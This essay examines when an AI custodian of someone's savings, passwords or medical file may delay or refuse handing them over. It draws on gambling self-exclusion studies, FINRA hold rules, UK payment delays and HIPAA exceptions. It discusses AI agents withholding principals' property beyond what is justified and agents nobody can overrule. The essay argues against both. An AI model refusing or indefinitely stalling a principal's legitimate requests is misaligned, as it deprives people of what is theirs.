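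*Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* used seven years of account records to compare players who had excluded themselves with similar players who had not. Self-exclusion reduced the time and money that players spent in the long term, but among the heaviest gamblers it reduced only the time. Heavy gamblers who had never excluded themselves also cut down, so a study without a comparison group would have overstated the effect of self-exclusion.

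Short bans appear less effective. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviews 55 studies, including a randomised trial of a seven-day ban that online gamblers could not shorten. The ban reduced their cravings but did not change how they gambled in the short term. A few days' wait is therefore unlikely to end the football gambler's habit. It is more likely to prevent a single panicked transfer, where the aim is only to get someone through a bad night.

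People also get round gambling bans they have asked for. In one scheme covering many venues, about a third of participants gambled somewhere they had asked to be kept out of, and those who complied did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught. Software can enforce every refusal, but few people are embarrassed in front of it. About 8% of Gamstop users have bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025), and some of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) describes the same problem in Sweden, where 9% of the 1,505 gamblers surveyed had excluded themselves at some point. If AI custodians held back money on a large scale, lenders might well advertise to the people waiting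 for it.

According to the review, gamblers who had asked casinos to ban them and gamblers who had the ban imposed on them had reduced their gambling by similar amounts eight years later. Choosing a restriction may therefore not make it work any better, which weakens one argument for advance arrangements. The case for getting the person's agreement first is that the money belongs to them.

A gambler who is banned by mistake only loses the chance to bet, and she can still turn to an unlicensed site. If an AI custodian withholds her savings, she can't get them elsewhere, so its refusal is both more effective and more dangerous than a gambling ban.

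### An arrangement for Ruth

Imagine that Ruth had set something up last spring, after a friend lost her savings to a caller. She could have borrowed the form from Dutch psychiatry. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, list what a self-binding directive must contain, including the conditions for treatment, the kind of care, how long it may last, how long the document stays valid and a person to contact. Ruth's version might read as follows:

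1. The arrangement applies if Ruth asks to send more than $5,000 in any seven days to accounts that she first paid less than three months ago or has never paid. It also applies if she asks for the login to her savings account.
2. The company holds back the login and any amount above $5,000. It goes on paying her rent, bills and medical costs. Her email password and medical file are not part of the arrangement.
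3. The wait lasts 72 hours from her request. If Ruth still wants the money or the login then, the company provides it without asking for a reason. It cannot extend the wait or start a new one for the same request.
4. Ruth's friend Miriam or her lawyer can end the wait at any hour by telephone. Neither can lengthen it, and nobody else has a say.
5. Ruth can cancel the arrangement whenever she likes, and the cancellation takes effect after seven days.
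6. The arrangement begins when Ruth has confirmed it twice, a week apart. It ends after a year unless she renews it.

The 72 hours come from British banks, which let customers block gambling payments on their cards. Gamstop notes that most of them wait 48 or 72 hours before lifting a block. Cancelling the arrangement takes longer than the wait for a payment, because otherwise a fraudster could tell Ruth to cancel first. She would still never wait more than three days for a payment. The second confirmation adapts Schelling's idea that people might have to ratify a hasty contract more than once. It also gives Ruth a chance to discover an arrangement that someone else has made from her phone. Miriam resembles the trusted contacts American brokers ask customers to name, except that she can release the money.

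The agent would give Ruth her password and file at eleven at night and send $5,000. If she is leaving her son, that should cover a hotel and perhaps a deposit, and Miriam could release the rest before midnight. A fraudster would get $5,000 but have to keep Ruth convinced for three more days to get the rest. Some could do that. The Singaporean woman who sent money to an oil-rig worker believed in him for about two years. If Ruth is in despair, the arrangement would do little to help her.

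### How arrangements fail

A simpler instruction, such as to hold Ruth's money if she doesn't seem herself, would leave the agent to decide whether misspelt messages at eleven at night meet that description. The arrangement was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Vague undertakings can also end in litigation. In a California case summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, a man rang a hotel because his wife was not answering her phone, and the hotel agreed to check on her and sent a maintenance worker to her room. The court could not settle the claim without a trial, because it was unclear how much the worker's company had undertaken to do.

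An exact trigger can also be exploited. A fraudster who learns the limit can ask for $4,900 a week and empty Ruth's account in about four months. But the agent could warn her each time, and she would have those four months to notice.

Ruth's life may also change. Schelling imagines a man who arranges to pay a heavy penalty if anyone catches him smoking, makes the arrangement hard to get out of, and then learns that he is dying and may as well smoke. Miriam might die or become close to Ruth's son, or Ruth might move to a city where a deposit costs $9,000. The three-day wait and the yearly renewal limit the harm these changes can do her. A two-year lock that nobody could lift would leave her pleading with software to recognise an emergency. The company may replace the model behind the agent several times, and a new model is less likely to misread "$5,000" than "doesn't seem herself".

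The worst failure occurs when Ruth doesn't know she has made an arrangement. A company's terms of service might include a clause on page 31 that authorises it to delay any transfer it considers contrary to her interests. She ticks the box because she wants her bills paid. The company has then given itself the power to override her and can describe every refusal as her choice.

Companies will be tempted to do this because so few people set limits when the choice is theirs. In a study of almost 50,000 online gamblers described by Riley and colleagues, 1.31% used a voluntary deposit limit. In another, 0.71% of gamblers who received messages encouraging them to set a limit did so, compared with 0.08% of those who received no message. If a company reports that all its users have arranged for it to hold their money, it has almost certainly made the arrangement for them. A company that wanted real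 consent would put the question on a separate page, have Ruth type in the sum and the names herself, and serve her just as well if she declined.

Even a careful form can't show whether someone is pressuring Ruth to sign it. Schelling was troubled most by the objection that employers, parole boards and spouses would start to demand "voluntary" restrictions. Swedish gamblers interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* said one reason they excluded themselves was to prove they were willing to quit, which may be healthy in one family and coercive in another. Ruth's son could sit beside her while she named him as the only person able to release her money. Dutch patients must have their capacity assessed when they write a directive, but that test wouldn't reveal pressure from her son, since Ruth would pass it with him in the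 room. Before the second confirmation, someone from the company should phone her when she is alone and ask whether the arrangement was her idea.

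## The case for a short hold while a human decides

Few people will set up an arrangement like the one imagined for Ruth. For everyone else, supporters of a short hold propose an AI custodian that may delay a request but not refuse it. When a request raises concern, the custodian confirms who is asking, warns her, alerts a person who can look into the matter, and tells her when the hold will end. On that date it hands over what she asked for, even if the concern remains, unless someone with authority has ordered otherwise.

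An employee of the company behind Ruth's agent should be able to release her money early. But if employees could also extend the hold whenever they felt uneasy, the company would be deciding whether Ruth gets her savings, and it would make little difference to her that a person made the decision instead of the agent. In the strict version of this position, only a court, a public body with legal power over the money, or somebody Ruth has appointed can extend the hold past its end date.

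A short hold lets the agent be wrong without ruining anyone. Holding for a day or two gives someone a chance to discover a fraudster, and if there isn't one, Ruth only waits that day or two.

### Time to check a claim

In the English case *Alexander v Southey* (1821), an insurance company's workers carried a man's goods to a warehouse after a fire, and one of the company's employees kept the key. When the owner asked for his goods, the employee said he would need an order from the office. The owner sued him for conversion and lost. The judges thought that sending the owner to the office was a reasonable answer from an employee in that position.

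Lawyers call such an answer a *qualified refusal*. Under section 239 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who reasonably doubts a claimant's right to a thing does not commit conversion by keeping it long enough to inquire. The English Court of Appeal accepted the same idea in *Clayton v Le Roy* (1911), a dispute over a stolen watch. The holder should say why he is waiting, and he must inquire. If he keeps the goods after settling his doubt, or lets weeks pass without asking anyone, his refusal is no longer qualified and he is liable.

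Ruth's agent can rely on this rule while it finds out whether she wrote the messages. It could ring the number it has used for two years, and if nobody answers, it could reasonably wait until morning. But the rule covers only doubt about her right to the money. Once the agent knows it is dealing with Ruth, it can't use the rule to delay while it considers whether she is being foolish, or even whether a caller has deceived her.

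A custodian may also know who is asking and still not know whom to pay. Suppose a couple run a bakery and their agent holds $30,000 of its takings. They separate, and each tells the agent to pay them and not the other. If the company behind the agent guesses wrong, it may have to pay twice. In a court procedure called *interpleader*, the company pays the money into court, names both bakers as claimants and leaves the case, and they argue their claims before a judge. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted as the basis of their commercial law, a warehouse that faces rival claims to goods gets a reasonable time either to work out who is right or to start an interpleader action.

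That is very close to what supporters of a hold want, since the warehouse can delay but a judge decides. But it doesn't help Ruth, because nobody else claims her $84,000. Her son may think she is unfit to manage the money, but that gives him no right to it. A custodian needs a further power, from a contract or from legislators and regulators, to hold her savings while somebody investigates a possible fraud.

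### The American brokers' rule

American brokerage firms have had such a power since February 2018. It comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* sets out the procedure:

1. The customer must be 65 or older, or an adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves her unable to protect her own interests.
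2. The firm must reasonably believe that someone has exploited her financially, is doing so, or has tried or will try to.
3. An employee in a supervisory, compliance or legal role authorises a hold on a particular withdrawal or trade.
4. The firm immediately starts an internal review of the facts.
5. Within two business days it tells everyone authorised to use the account, and any "trusted contact" the customer has named, about the hold and the reason for it. It may leave out anyone who is unavailable or whom it reasonably believes to be involved in the exploitation.
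6. The hold ends after 15 business days. The firm can add 10 if its review supports its belief, and 30 more if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court. Any of these can end the hold sooner or extend it.

Without outside intervention, a hold can therefore last at most 55 business days, or eleven weeks. Ruth is seventy-one, so the rule would cover her if a broker held her savings.

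The third step matters most for an AI custodian. A broker's software can flag a withdrawal, but a person has to authorise the hold, and the firm must record that person's name and title. An AI company could copy this by letting its agent pause a request only until an employee looks at it. In the earlier example of a company with two million users, the agent wrongly flagged two thousand people a month. Spending half an hour on each case would take a thousand hours a month, the work of six or seven employees. The company would also have to pay to review the genuine frauds and to staff night shifts, but it should still be able to afford human review.

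FINRA's definition of financial exploitation includes wrongfully "withholding" a customer's money. A company that prolonged holds to earn fees on the balances would be doing to Ruth what the rule is meant to prevent.

The rule gives firms only limited legal protection. It is a *safe harbour*, meaning that a firm that follows it does not breach three other FINRA rules. It does not stop customers from suing, and it does not protect an AI company that isn't a FINRA member. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, notes that most states also have laws that allow brokers and investment advisers to delay suspicious withdrawals and require them to report suspected exploitation of older people.

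The rule also doesn't require a firm to hold anything. PIABA wants an explicit duty to delay a payment or take other protective steps when a firm suspects fraud. Such a duty would help customers whose brokers ignore obvious warnings. But if an AI company could be liable for failing to hold and not for holding, its innocent users would have to wait more often.

### The pending proposals

Firms could originally hold money for at most 25 business days. In January 2022, the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* allowed the longer holds now in force and extended the rule to cover trades as well as withdrawals. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, published in January 2026, proposed three more extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum to 145 business days, or nearly seven months.

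The reason was that outside authorities were slow. Firms said that adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of older and vulnerable people, had often not finished when the 55 days ran out and sometimes did not answer requests for an update. The agencies' national association said financial cases can take more than a year. In a 2020 survey, 53% of responding firms told FINRA they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Asked how long the slower matters took on average, 59% said 51 to 100 business days.

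The same notice proposed a separate Rule 2166 for customers of any age. A firm that reasonably believed a customer was the target of fraud could delay a withdrawal or trade for up to five business days. It would have to notify her and any trusted contact within two business days. FINRA calls this delay a "speed bump". The firm would use the time to reach the customer away from the fraudster, tell her how that kind of scam works and try to persuade her not to go ahead. If she still wanted to go ahead, the delay would expire unless a regulator, a public agency or a court had extended it. This is closer to the strict version of a short hold than Rule 2165 is, because the firm cannot extend the delay itself.

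By August, FINRA had lengthened the proposed hold from five days to ten. FINRA (2026) announced that it had filed both proposals with the SEC on 13 August. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that brokerage firms and advocacy groups had asked for more time, and that FINRA argues in the filing that ten days would make it easier to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps meet her in person. FINRA had made the same argument in January but chosen five days because a longer delay could make customers miss investment opportunities and intrude on their autonomy, and those drawbacks are no smaller now.

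The SEC has not yet decided. FINRA's policy agenda of 12 October listed the filing as pending, and the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* shows no ruling up to 23 November. The SEC generally has 240 days to decide after a proposal appears in the Federal Register, so its decision could come as late as spring 2027.

Ten days may suit a broker who has to arrange a visit to a customer's house. Ruth's agent is already talking to her, and a trained employee could join the conversation within minutes, so an AI company that adopted the brokers' time limit would be allowing for delays it doesn't have.

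### The British delay

A British bank normally has to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let it take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It must have those grounds by the end of the first business day, and it may use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and the reason, unless that would be unlawful.

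The British rule applies to customers of any age and sets a much shorter deadline than the American rule for older customers. It also makes the bank cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay, which gives the bank some reason to finish quickly. FINRA's two rules contain no such provision. An AI company that had to pay for each day of a mistaken hold would probably hire enough staff to answer its phones late at night.

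The power covers only sterling payments within the United Kingdom, so it would not have stopped the £700,000 that Fiona Philipp sent to the United Arab Emirates. A fraudster who knows the rule has a reason to ask for a foreign transfer.

### Someone else to call

Brokers must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when an ordinary customer opens an account. The firm can call this person if it suspects fraud, if the customer seems confused or if it cannot reach her. The contact has no power over the account and cannot approve or block a withdrawal. A sister who knows that Ruth has been looking at flats could resolve the firm's concern in a two-minute call, when a compliance officer might otherwise spend a week investigating.

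FINRA cites a 2024 survey in which 53% of investors said they had no trusted contact, while 42% said they had one, up from 38% in 2021. Of those without one, 81% did not recall being asked to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to. FINRA now wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and let customers choose one person for all their accounts. An AI agent could raise the number of people with a contact more directly by asking users to name one during setup and again each year.

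If Ruth named her son as her contact two years ago, a broker would have to tell him about the hold unless it could not reach him or reasonably believed he was exploiting her. Her request not to tell him might not be enough to justify that belief. If the broker discovered the exploitation only after telling him, it could not undo the disclosure. In its answers to common questions, FINRA advises a firm that has left out a suspected contact to notify him if its investigation clears him. An AI custodian would be sensible to investigate first too, because it can tell the son later.

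The proposed Rule 2166 would extend the same duty to customers with no sign of vulnerability. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, would prefer to make contacting other people optional in such cases. A forty-year-old moving money before a divorce may not want his broker to call the brother he named at twenty-five. An AI agent would do even better to let the principal decide at the time. It could say, "I'd like to call Miriam. Is there someone you would rather I called?" If Ruth rejects everyone, an employee of the company can still speak to her.

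### Whether warnings and delays work

The most recent figures come from Singapore, where the police and five banks run two-month operations to find people in the middle of a scam. They use software to exchange information faster, and they text the likely victims, urging them to stop paying. In January and February 2026, they sent over 2,200 messages to more than 2,100 customers and foiled over 300 scams, which the police estimate averted about S$24 million in losses (Singapore Police Force, *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 300 Ongoing Scams*, 2026). In May and June, they sent over 3,800 messages and foiled more than 600 scams, which the police estimate averted over S$38 million (Singapore Police Force, *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts*, 2026).

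These operations sent people warnings but left them free to go on paying. If the figures are roughly right, they support warning people and then doing as they ask at least as well as they support a short hold.

The police do not explain how they calculate the losses averted, and any such figure requires a guess about what people would have done without the message. If a text message stops a man who has sent S$5,000 to a scammer and has S$60,000 left, the police might count the S$60,000, the S$5,000 he was about to send next, or nothing, because his daughter was going to find out the next day anyway. The January and February estimate works out at about S$80,000 for each scam foiled, roughly sixty times the median scam loss in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Some of that gap could come from a few very large cases, which the operations may have concentrated on, or from a generous assumption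 about how much more the victims would have lost.

Even the number of scams foiled is hard to interpret. Stomp's news report *Over $34.2 million in losses prevented after 3,500 scam attempts thwarted* covers the operation in November and December 2025. It gives over 3,500 scam attempts disrupted and over 3,500 people warned, so the count appears to treat every warning as a success. In the next operation, the police counted about one foiled scam for every seven people they warned. They may have started counting only cases where they could tell that someone had stopped paying. The other six people may not have been involved in a scam, may already have stopped paying, or may have ignored the warning.

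A comparison group would give a much better answer. When the police lack the staff to send every warning at once, they could send some a day later and compare what the two groups paid during that day. An AI company could easily do the same with warnings about less urgent requests, and publish how many users changed their minds and how many of the delayed users turned out to be right.

It should also take into account that the Singaporean police start with better evidence than an AI custodian has. According to Stomp, the people who received warnings in late 2025 had already sent money to accounts linked to scams. The only evidence Ruth's agent has is that the account number is new to it.

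The case for a delay relies more on psychology than the case for a warning does. The FBI advises people to "take a beat" before they pay, and FINRA says strong emotion can make people easier to defraud. In a laboratory study published in 2018, Katharina Kircanski and colleagues made older adults excited or angry and then showed them misleading advertisements. Both groups were more willing to buy than older adults who had stayed calm. This is some reason to expect a pause to help a frightened customer, but the participants were not talking to a real fraudster or waiting for a broker to release their savings.

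A hold is useful mainly because somebody can talk to the customer during it. Delay by itself probably achieves little if the fraudster can use the time too, as Singapore's two longest restriction orders suggest. If the company freezes $84,000 on a Friday night and doesn't ring Ruth until Tuesday, the fraudster has three days to convince her that the bank is lying.

### What a few days can cost

FINRA concedes that holds may cause customers to miss opportunities and time-sensitive payments, and says it cannot estimate the cost. Some customers will probably also resent the delay, whatever it costs them. Yon (2026), in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, writes as an individual investor who supports fighting fraud but fears "unjustified interference" in the name of protection.

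Suppose a man is buying a house and has to pay a $60,000 deposit by Friday. On Thursday his AI agent receives new account details for the seller's lawyer and holds the payment for five business days. By the time the hold ends, the seller has accepted another offer. The British rule would make a bank cover his interest and charges, but it would not get him the house. Still, the agent had good reason for suspicion, because fraudsters often impersonate lawyers and send buyers new account details at the last moment. An employee could check the details in ten minutes by calling the lawyer's office on a number from an earlier letter. The deposit could then reach the right account on time, even if the new details came from a fraudster.

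Counting in business days also makes a hold longer than it sounds. Five business days always include a weekend, and if Ruth made her request on a Friday night, a broker could wait until Tuesday to tell her about the hold. She could spend three days not knowing whether her money was late, lost or stolen. An AI agent can write to her in a second, so it should tell her about the hold immediately.

If Ruth is leaving because her son bullies her, even a one-night hold may be too long, because it could keep her in the house until he finds her suitcase. The agent could reduce the danger by delaying only the transfer to the unfamiliar account and paying for a hotel and a taxi immediately. FINRA has proposed a similar rule for brokers, who could flag a whole account only if they let regular bills and other legitimate payments through. But if Ruth has to leave tonight, she may also need a deposit for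 a flat, and the agent can't know every cost she will face.

A reasonable hold for Ruth might last 24 hours, with $2,000 available immediately. The agent would warn her about fraud, tell her exactly when the rest would be available, and bring in an employee trained in scams, domestic abuse and suicide. The employee would ask to speak to her alone and could release everything at once. If she said she had found a flat and gave a believable account of it, he should release the money without asking for proof. If she was in despair, he could stay on the line and help her reach a crisis service. If a fraudster had told her what to say, the employee might not notice, and the hold would only have delayed the loss of her savings by a few hours.

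Ruth should also get the money after 24 hours if no employee has called. The company chose to offer a service that holds people's savings at night, so the company, not Ruth, should bear the consequences of a staff shortage.

### When delay becomes refusal

Another danger is that a short hold can become a long one. The maximum hold for American brokers has gone from 25 business days to 55 and may soon reach 145, each time because investigations took longer than the rule allowed. To someone who needs her money for rent, a seven-month delay is no better than a refusal. InvestmentNews reports that even the American Securities Association, an industry group, has warned against "months-long freezes".

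Under the proposed extensions, a firm could hold money beyond 55 days only if it has asked the authority about the case, still believes that someone is exploiting the customer, and has not received a response. The firm can therefore keep holding the money because the authority has not responded, whereas under a strict short hold it would have to release the money for the same reason.

Supporters of the extensions can point out that a firm deadline will sometimes let a thief take more money before a busy investigator reaches the case. A nephew who is emptying his aunt's account, for example, could take the rest when the hold expires. Anyone who supports short holds has to accept that risk. But FINRA already lets an authority extend a hold informally, by telephone or email, without a court order, so an investigator who thinks the aunt is in danger can protect her money with a short call. The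 proposed extensions would mostly apply when nobody has made that call in eleven weeks, and the customer would have to keep waiting for the money.

A company can also get round a deadline by placing a new hold when the customer repeats a request. Rule 2165 counts the days from the hold on a particular withdrawal or trade, and has no provision for a customer who gives up and submits the same request a month later. An AI agent that treated each of Ruth's messages as a new request could renew a 24-hour hold every night. The agent should be allowed one hold for the same money and recipient, and a second only if new evidence emerges, such as a police report naming the account.

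Firms can also use contracts to get around a time limit. FINRA notes that some already rely on clauses in their account agreements to hold suspicious payments, sometimes for more than five business days. Rule 2166 would protect firms that use its speed bump, but it would not stop others from holding payments longer under their own agreements. An AI company could likewise use its terms of service to escape a time limit.

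## Whether money, passwords and records need different rules

If Ruth's agent withheld her savings for 24 hours, she could still email her friend Miriam to ask for a bed for the night, but if it withheld her email password for that long, she might have no way to ask. People usually argue for the five answers with cars and cash in mind. A custodian that applied one rule to everything would be too strict with some of Ruth's things and too careless with others.

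The differences depend on whether the agent can undo a release, whether it can release only part of the thing, and what else Ruth loses while she waits:

| Thing held | Can the agent undo a release? | Can it release part? | What else does Ruth lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank | Sometimes, if it acts fast | Yes, any amount | Whatever she needed to pay for |
| Cryptocurrency | No | Yes, any amount | The same, plus any fall in the price |
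| Main email password | Partly: she can change it, but a thief keeps what he has copied | Only some of what it opens | Most of her other accounts |
| Medical file | No, once someone has read it | Yes, page by page | Treatment that depends on it |

### Money that comes back and money that doesn't

Money in a bank is the easiest of the three to withhold briefly, because the agent can send Ruth $2,000 tonight and the rest tomorrow, and the company can repay any interest and late fees.

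The harm from a mistaken payment depends on the kind of money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) compares ordinary money with cryptocurrency, a form of digital money. Ordinary money passes through banks, which can halt a suspicious payment, freeze an account and often reverse a payment that went to the wrong person. A network of computers records cryptocurrency payments in a shared ledger called a blockchain, and once the network has accepted a payment, nobody can reverse it. The ledger shows the address that received the money but not who owns that address.

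The difference is smaller in a fraud, because thieves move money quickly and the bank may have nothing left to recover. Fiona Philipp lost £700,000 that she sent by ordinary bank transfer. But a victim who calls her bank within an hour has some chance of getting her money back, and in Britain she may have a right to reimbursement. If Ruth's agent sends $84,000 in bitcoin to a swindler, it can do almost nothing to get the money back, even if it discovers the mistake a minute later.

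This is a good reason to check a cryptocurrency payment more carefully before making it. But withholding cryptocurrency can also do more damage. Spending it requires a *private key*, a long secret number. If only the agent has the key, there is no bank branch where Ruth can show her passport and get access. A court could order the company to hand over the key, but if the company has gone bankrupt and wiped its servers, nobody can issue another. An agent's reasons to pause are therefore strongest with cryptocurrency, but so are Ruth's reasons not to leave the decision to the agent.

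The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by returning the money in another form. Marino and Juels note that governments still have some control over the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and over companies that store users' keys. If Ruth agrees, the agent could sell her bitcoin and pay the proceeds into a bank account in her name. A thief would then have to get past the bank's checks to take the money. If she wants the bitcoin itself, the agent should send it to an address whose key she holds. Sending $20 worth first would catch a mistyped address, but not one supplied by a thief.

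A *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain and can pay out cryptocurrency automatically, could also prevent a company from extending a short hold. Marino and Juels explain that nobody can alter the program once it is running, including the person who wrote it. A company could put Ruth's money into one that pays her after 24 hours. But the program would still pay on time if a thief stole her key during those 24 hours.

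Some developers are building agents that control cryptocurrency and run on decentralised systems with no single operator. Marino and Juels worry that nobody could shut down such an agent if it started a pyramid scheme. If the agent refused to return someone's savings, no employee could release them and no court could make it obey. An agent that nobody can overrule should therefore have no discretion to withhold anything.

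### Passwords and what they open

Most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email, so anyone who controls Ruth's email can probably get into her pharmacy and phone accounts, and perhaps her bank account. An agent therefore has reason to be careful about giving her email password to a stranger.

But Ruth needs the email account for the same things. Without it she may be unable to reorder her heart tablets, get a login code for work, read a message about tomorrow's hospital appointment or write to a domestic abuse charity. She might not even be able to complain about the agent, if the company's complaints form sends a confirmation link to that account.

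If the agent fears that a fraudster will use the owner's email to reach her savings, it should give her the password and protect the savings another way, for example by asking the bank to require a telephone call before any large transfer. Withholding the password would lock her out of all her accounts to protect one. The code to a gun safe or pill cabinet is different because it opens only one thing, so withholding it overnight usually deprives the owner of little else.

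It would also be better for the agent to start the email provider's reset process than to type the password into the chat. The provider then sends a code to Ruth's phone, and she chooses a new password. The agent no longer knows the password or has sole control of the account. Someone who has broken into her chat with the agent but doesn't have her phone can't get the password. A fraudster could still phone her and ask her to read out the code, so the agent should warn her first. It should also check where the provider sends security notices, because if she once gave her son's address as a backup, a reset at eleven at night would alert him.

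Resetting a password can also limit the damage from a mistaken release. If Ruth realises in the morning that she gave a thief her password, she can change it and sign out every other device. But he may have changed it first, and he will still have any letters he copied.

While somebody checks who is asking, the agent can offer *limited-scope access*, which lets a person do some things in an account but not others. Many online services already let a user allow an app to read her calendar without giving it her password, and withdraw the permission later. During a hold, Ruth's agent could show her new messages, send the ones she writes and reorder her tablets, but refuse to reset the passwords of her other accounts. This is much better than locking her out, but it should last no more than a few hours, because the agent would see everything she sent, including a letter to a lawyer about the agent.

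Emergency access can solve the problem in advance. Bitwarden, a password manager, lets a user name a trusted contact who can ask to see her passwords. The contact gets access after a waiting period the user chose, unless the user refuses in time. That helps if Ruth is unconscious. To protect her from the agent, the company could give her a recovery code on paper on the first day, so that she could get into her email without its help. Her son might find the paper in a drawer, so Miriam may be a better person to keep it.

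Withholding someone's main email password for longer than it takes to confirm that she is the one asking is hard to justify. A company could do her serious harm by withholding it overnight, even if it can hold $82,000 of her savings for the same night without much harm.

### When a clinic can refuse a patient her records

The most developed written test for withholding comes from American health law. Clinics hold records that patients have a right to see, and doctors sometimes fear that reading them will harm a patient.

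Patients' right to see their records comes from the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds *covered entities*, mainly health-care providers and insurers. *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020), section 164.524 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets patients inspect and copy their records, apart from psychotherapy notes and material prepared for legal proceedings. A clinic can refuse some requests without offering a review, such as when a prisoner's copy would endanger other inmates. It can also do so when a patient joining a research trial agreed in advance to go without her trial records until the research ends, as long as the clinic told her that she would get access back then.

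Three further grounds concern harm, and each requires the judgement of a licensed health-care professional:

- The patient's access is reasonably likely to endanger her life or physical safety, or someone else's.
- The record mentions another person, other than a health-care provider, and access is reasonably likely to cause that person substantial harm.
- The patient's personal representative is asking, and giving him access is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm to the patient or someone else.

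ONC, the federal office for health information technology, says in *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize* that substantial harm can be emotional or psychological. A doctor can therefore refuse a patient's representative more easily than the patient herself. If Ruth's son had authority over her medical care, a doctor could refuse to give him her file because the son was likely to use it to torment her, but could not refuse Ruth merely because the file would upset her. An AI custodian should likewise be more suspicious of someone asking on its principal's behalf than of the principal.

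The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expects clinics to withhold records for a patient's own safety only in "extremely rare circumstances". HHS's *Under what circumstances may a covered entity deny an individual’s request* gives the example of a suicidal patient whose doctor judges that the information is reasonably likely to lead her to take her own life. A mere possibility of harm is not enough, and neither is a worry that she won't understand what she reads. A clinic also can't require a patient to explain why she wants her records, or refuse them because it dislikes her reason. Ruth's silence about her plans would therefore not be a reason to refuse her.

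A clinic that refuses on one of the three harm grounds must give the patient the rest of the file if it can. It must explain the refusal in writing and tell her how to complain. If she asks for a review, a licensed professional who took no part in the original decision must make a new one.

Clinics have had 30 days to answer a request, with one 30-day extension. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new rule cuts the initial period to 15 days but keeps the single 30-day extension. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to a review by Congress's auditors (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and clinics then have another 180 days to comply. Even 15 days would be too long for Ruth if she is leaving in the morning.

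### The six conditions for preventing harm

Separate federal rules prohibit health-care providers, developers of certified health software and the networks that exchange records from *information blocking*, which means obstructing people's lawful access to electronic health records. *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), includes an exception for withholding that prevents harm, in section 171.201. Its six conditions would be demanding for an AI custodian holding a medical file to meet.

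**Reasonable belief.** Whoever withholds the record must reasonably believe that doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm that access would otherwise create. ONC's *Will the Preventing Harm Exception cover practices interfering with a patient's access* (2021) confirms that the harm need not be imminent. This makes the exception broader in one way than the defence of necessity, which usually requires an emergency. If a patient threatens in January to kill his sister in the spring, his doctor can immediately withhold the page of his file that gives her new address. An AI company could sometimes meet this condition, but Ruth's messages fall far short of it. Even if she is in despair, nothing suggests that reading her old blood tests would put her in more danger.

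**A hold must be no broader than necessary.** A clinic can't delay all test results for several days so that doctors can check them for anything dangerous, according to ONC's *Would the Preventing Harm Exception cover a “blanket” several day delay* (2021). But a doctor who orders a test can decide beforehand that the result would endanger a particular patient. An AI agent might meet this condition well, since it can search a thousand pages in seconds and withhold only one, but it would fail if it automatically held every medical file for 24 hours.

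**Individual judgement by a clinician.** A licensed health-care professional who has treated the patient, now or in the past, must judge the risk for that patient. Ruth's agent can't do this, because it has paid her bills for two years but has no licence and has never treated her. A doctor the company hired for the night shift wouldn't qualify either, because he would never have treated her. The agent would have to find one of her own doctors.

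The rule allows one alternative, which applies when the risk comes from data that someone knows or reasonably suspects to be wrong, corrupted or about another patient. An agent could use this if, for example, a clinic sent it another Ruth's list of medicines, with the same date of birth and a dose that could kill the Ruth who asked for her records. The agent could hold back that list until the clinic had checked it and give her everything else. It should tell her why the list is missing.

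The harm must be one that would let a clinic refuse access under HIPAA. According to ONC's *Do the Preventing Harm Exception requirements for the type of harm align* (2021), when a patient asks for her own record, this usually means danger to someone's life or physical safety. Even a well-founded fear that a fraudster would use Ruth's insurance number to steal from her would not count. If the agent doubts that the request came from Ruth, the exception for security risks fits better. A holder with no written security policy must show that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access. Calling Ruth's usual number would often interfere less.

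If a clinician has judged the risk, the patient keeps any right to ask for a review, and the reviewer may reverse the decision. The company could hire a licensed professional to do the review, but it could not simply ask a second copy of the same AI model, which would have no licence and would probably repeat the first copy's mistakes.

The holder can follow a written policy based on relevant expertise if it applies the policy consistently and without discrimination. Software is good at applying a written rule consistently, but a rule that treats poor spelling as a warning sign could still be discriminatory. Without a policy, the holder must base its decision on the facts of the case, both when it decides and for as long as it withholds the record, so a clinic can't keep withholding a file because of a danger that has passed.

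An AI custodian acting alone therefore could not use this exception to keep an accurate medical file from the patient it describes. It could only raise its concern with her doctor. That seems right, because the first condition does not require imminent harm, which makes it easy to apply too broadly, and the requirement for a clinician who knows the patient is the main limit on it.

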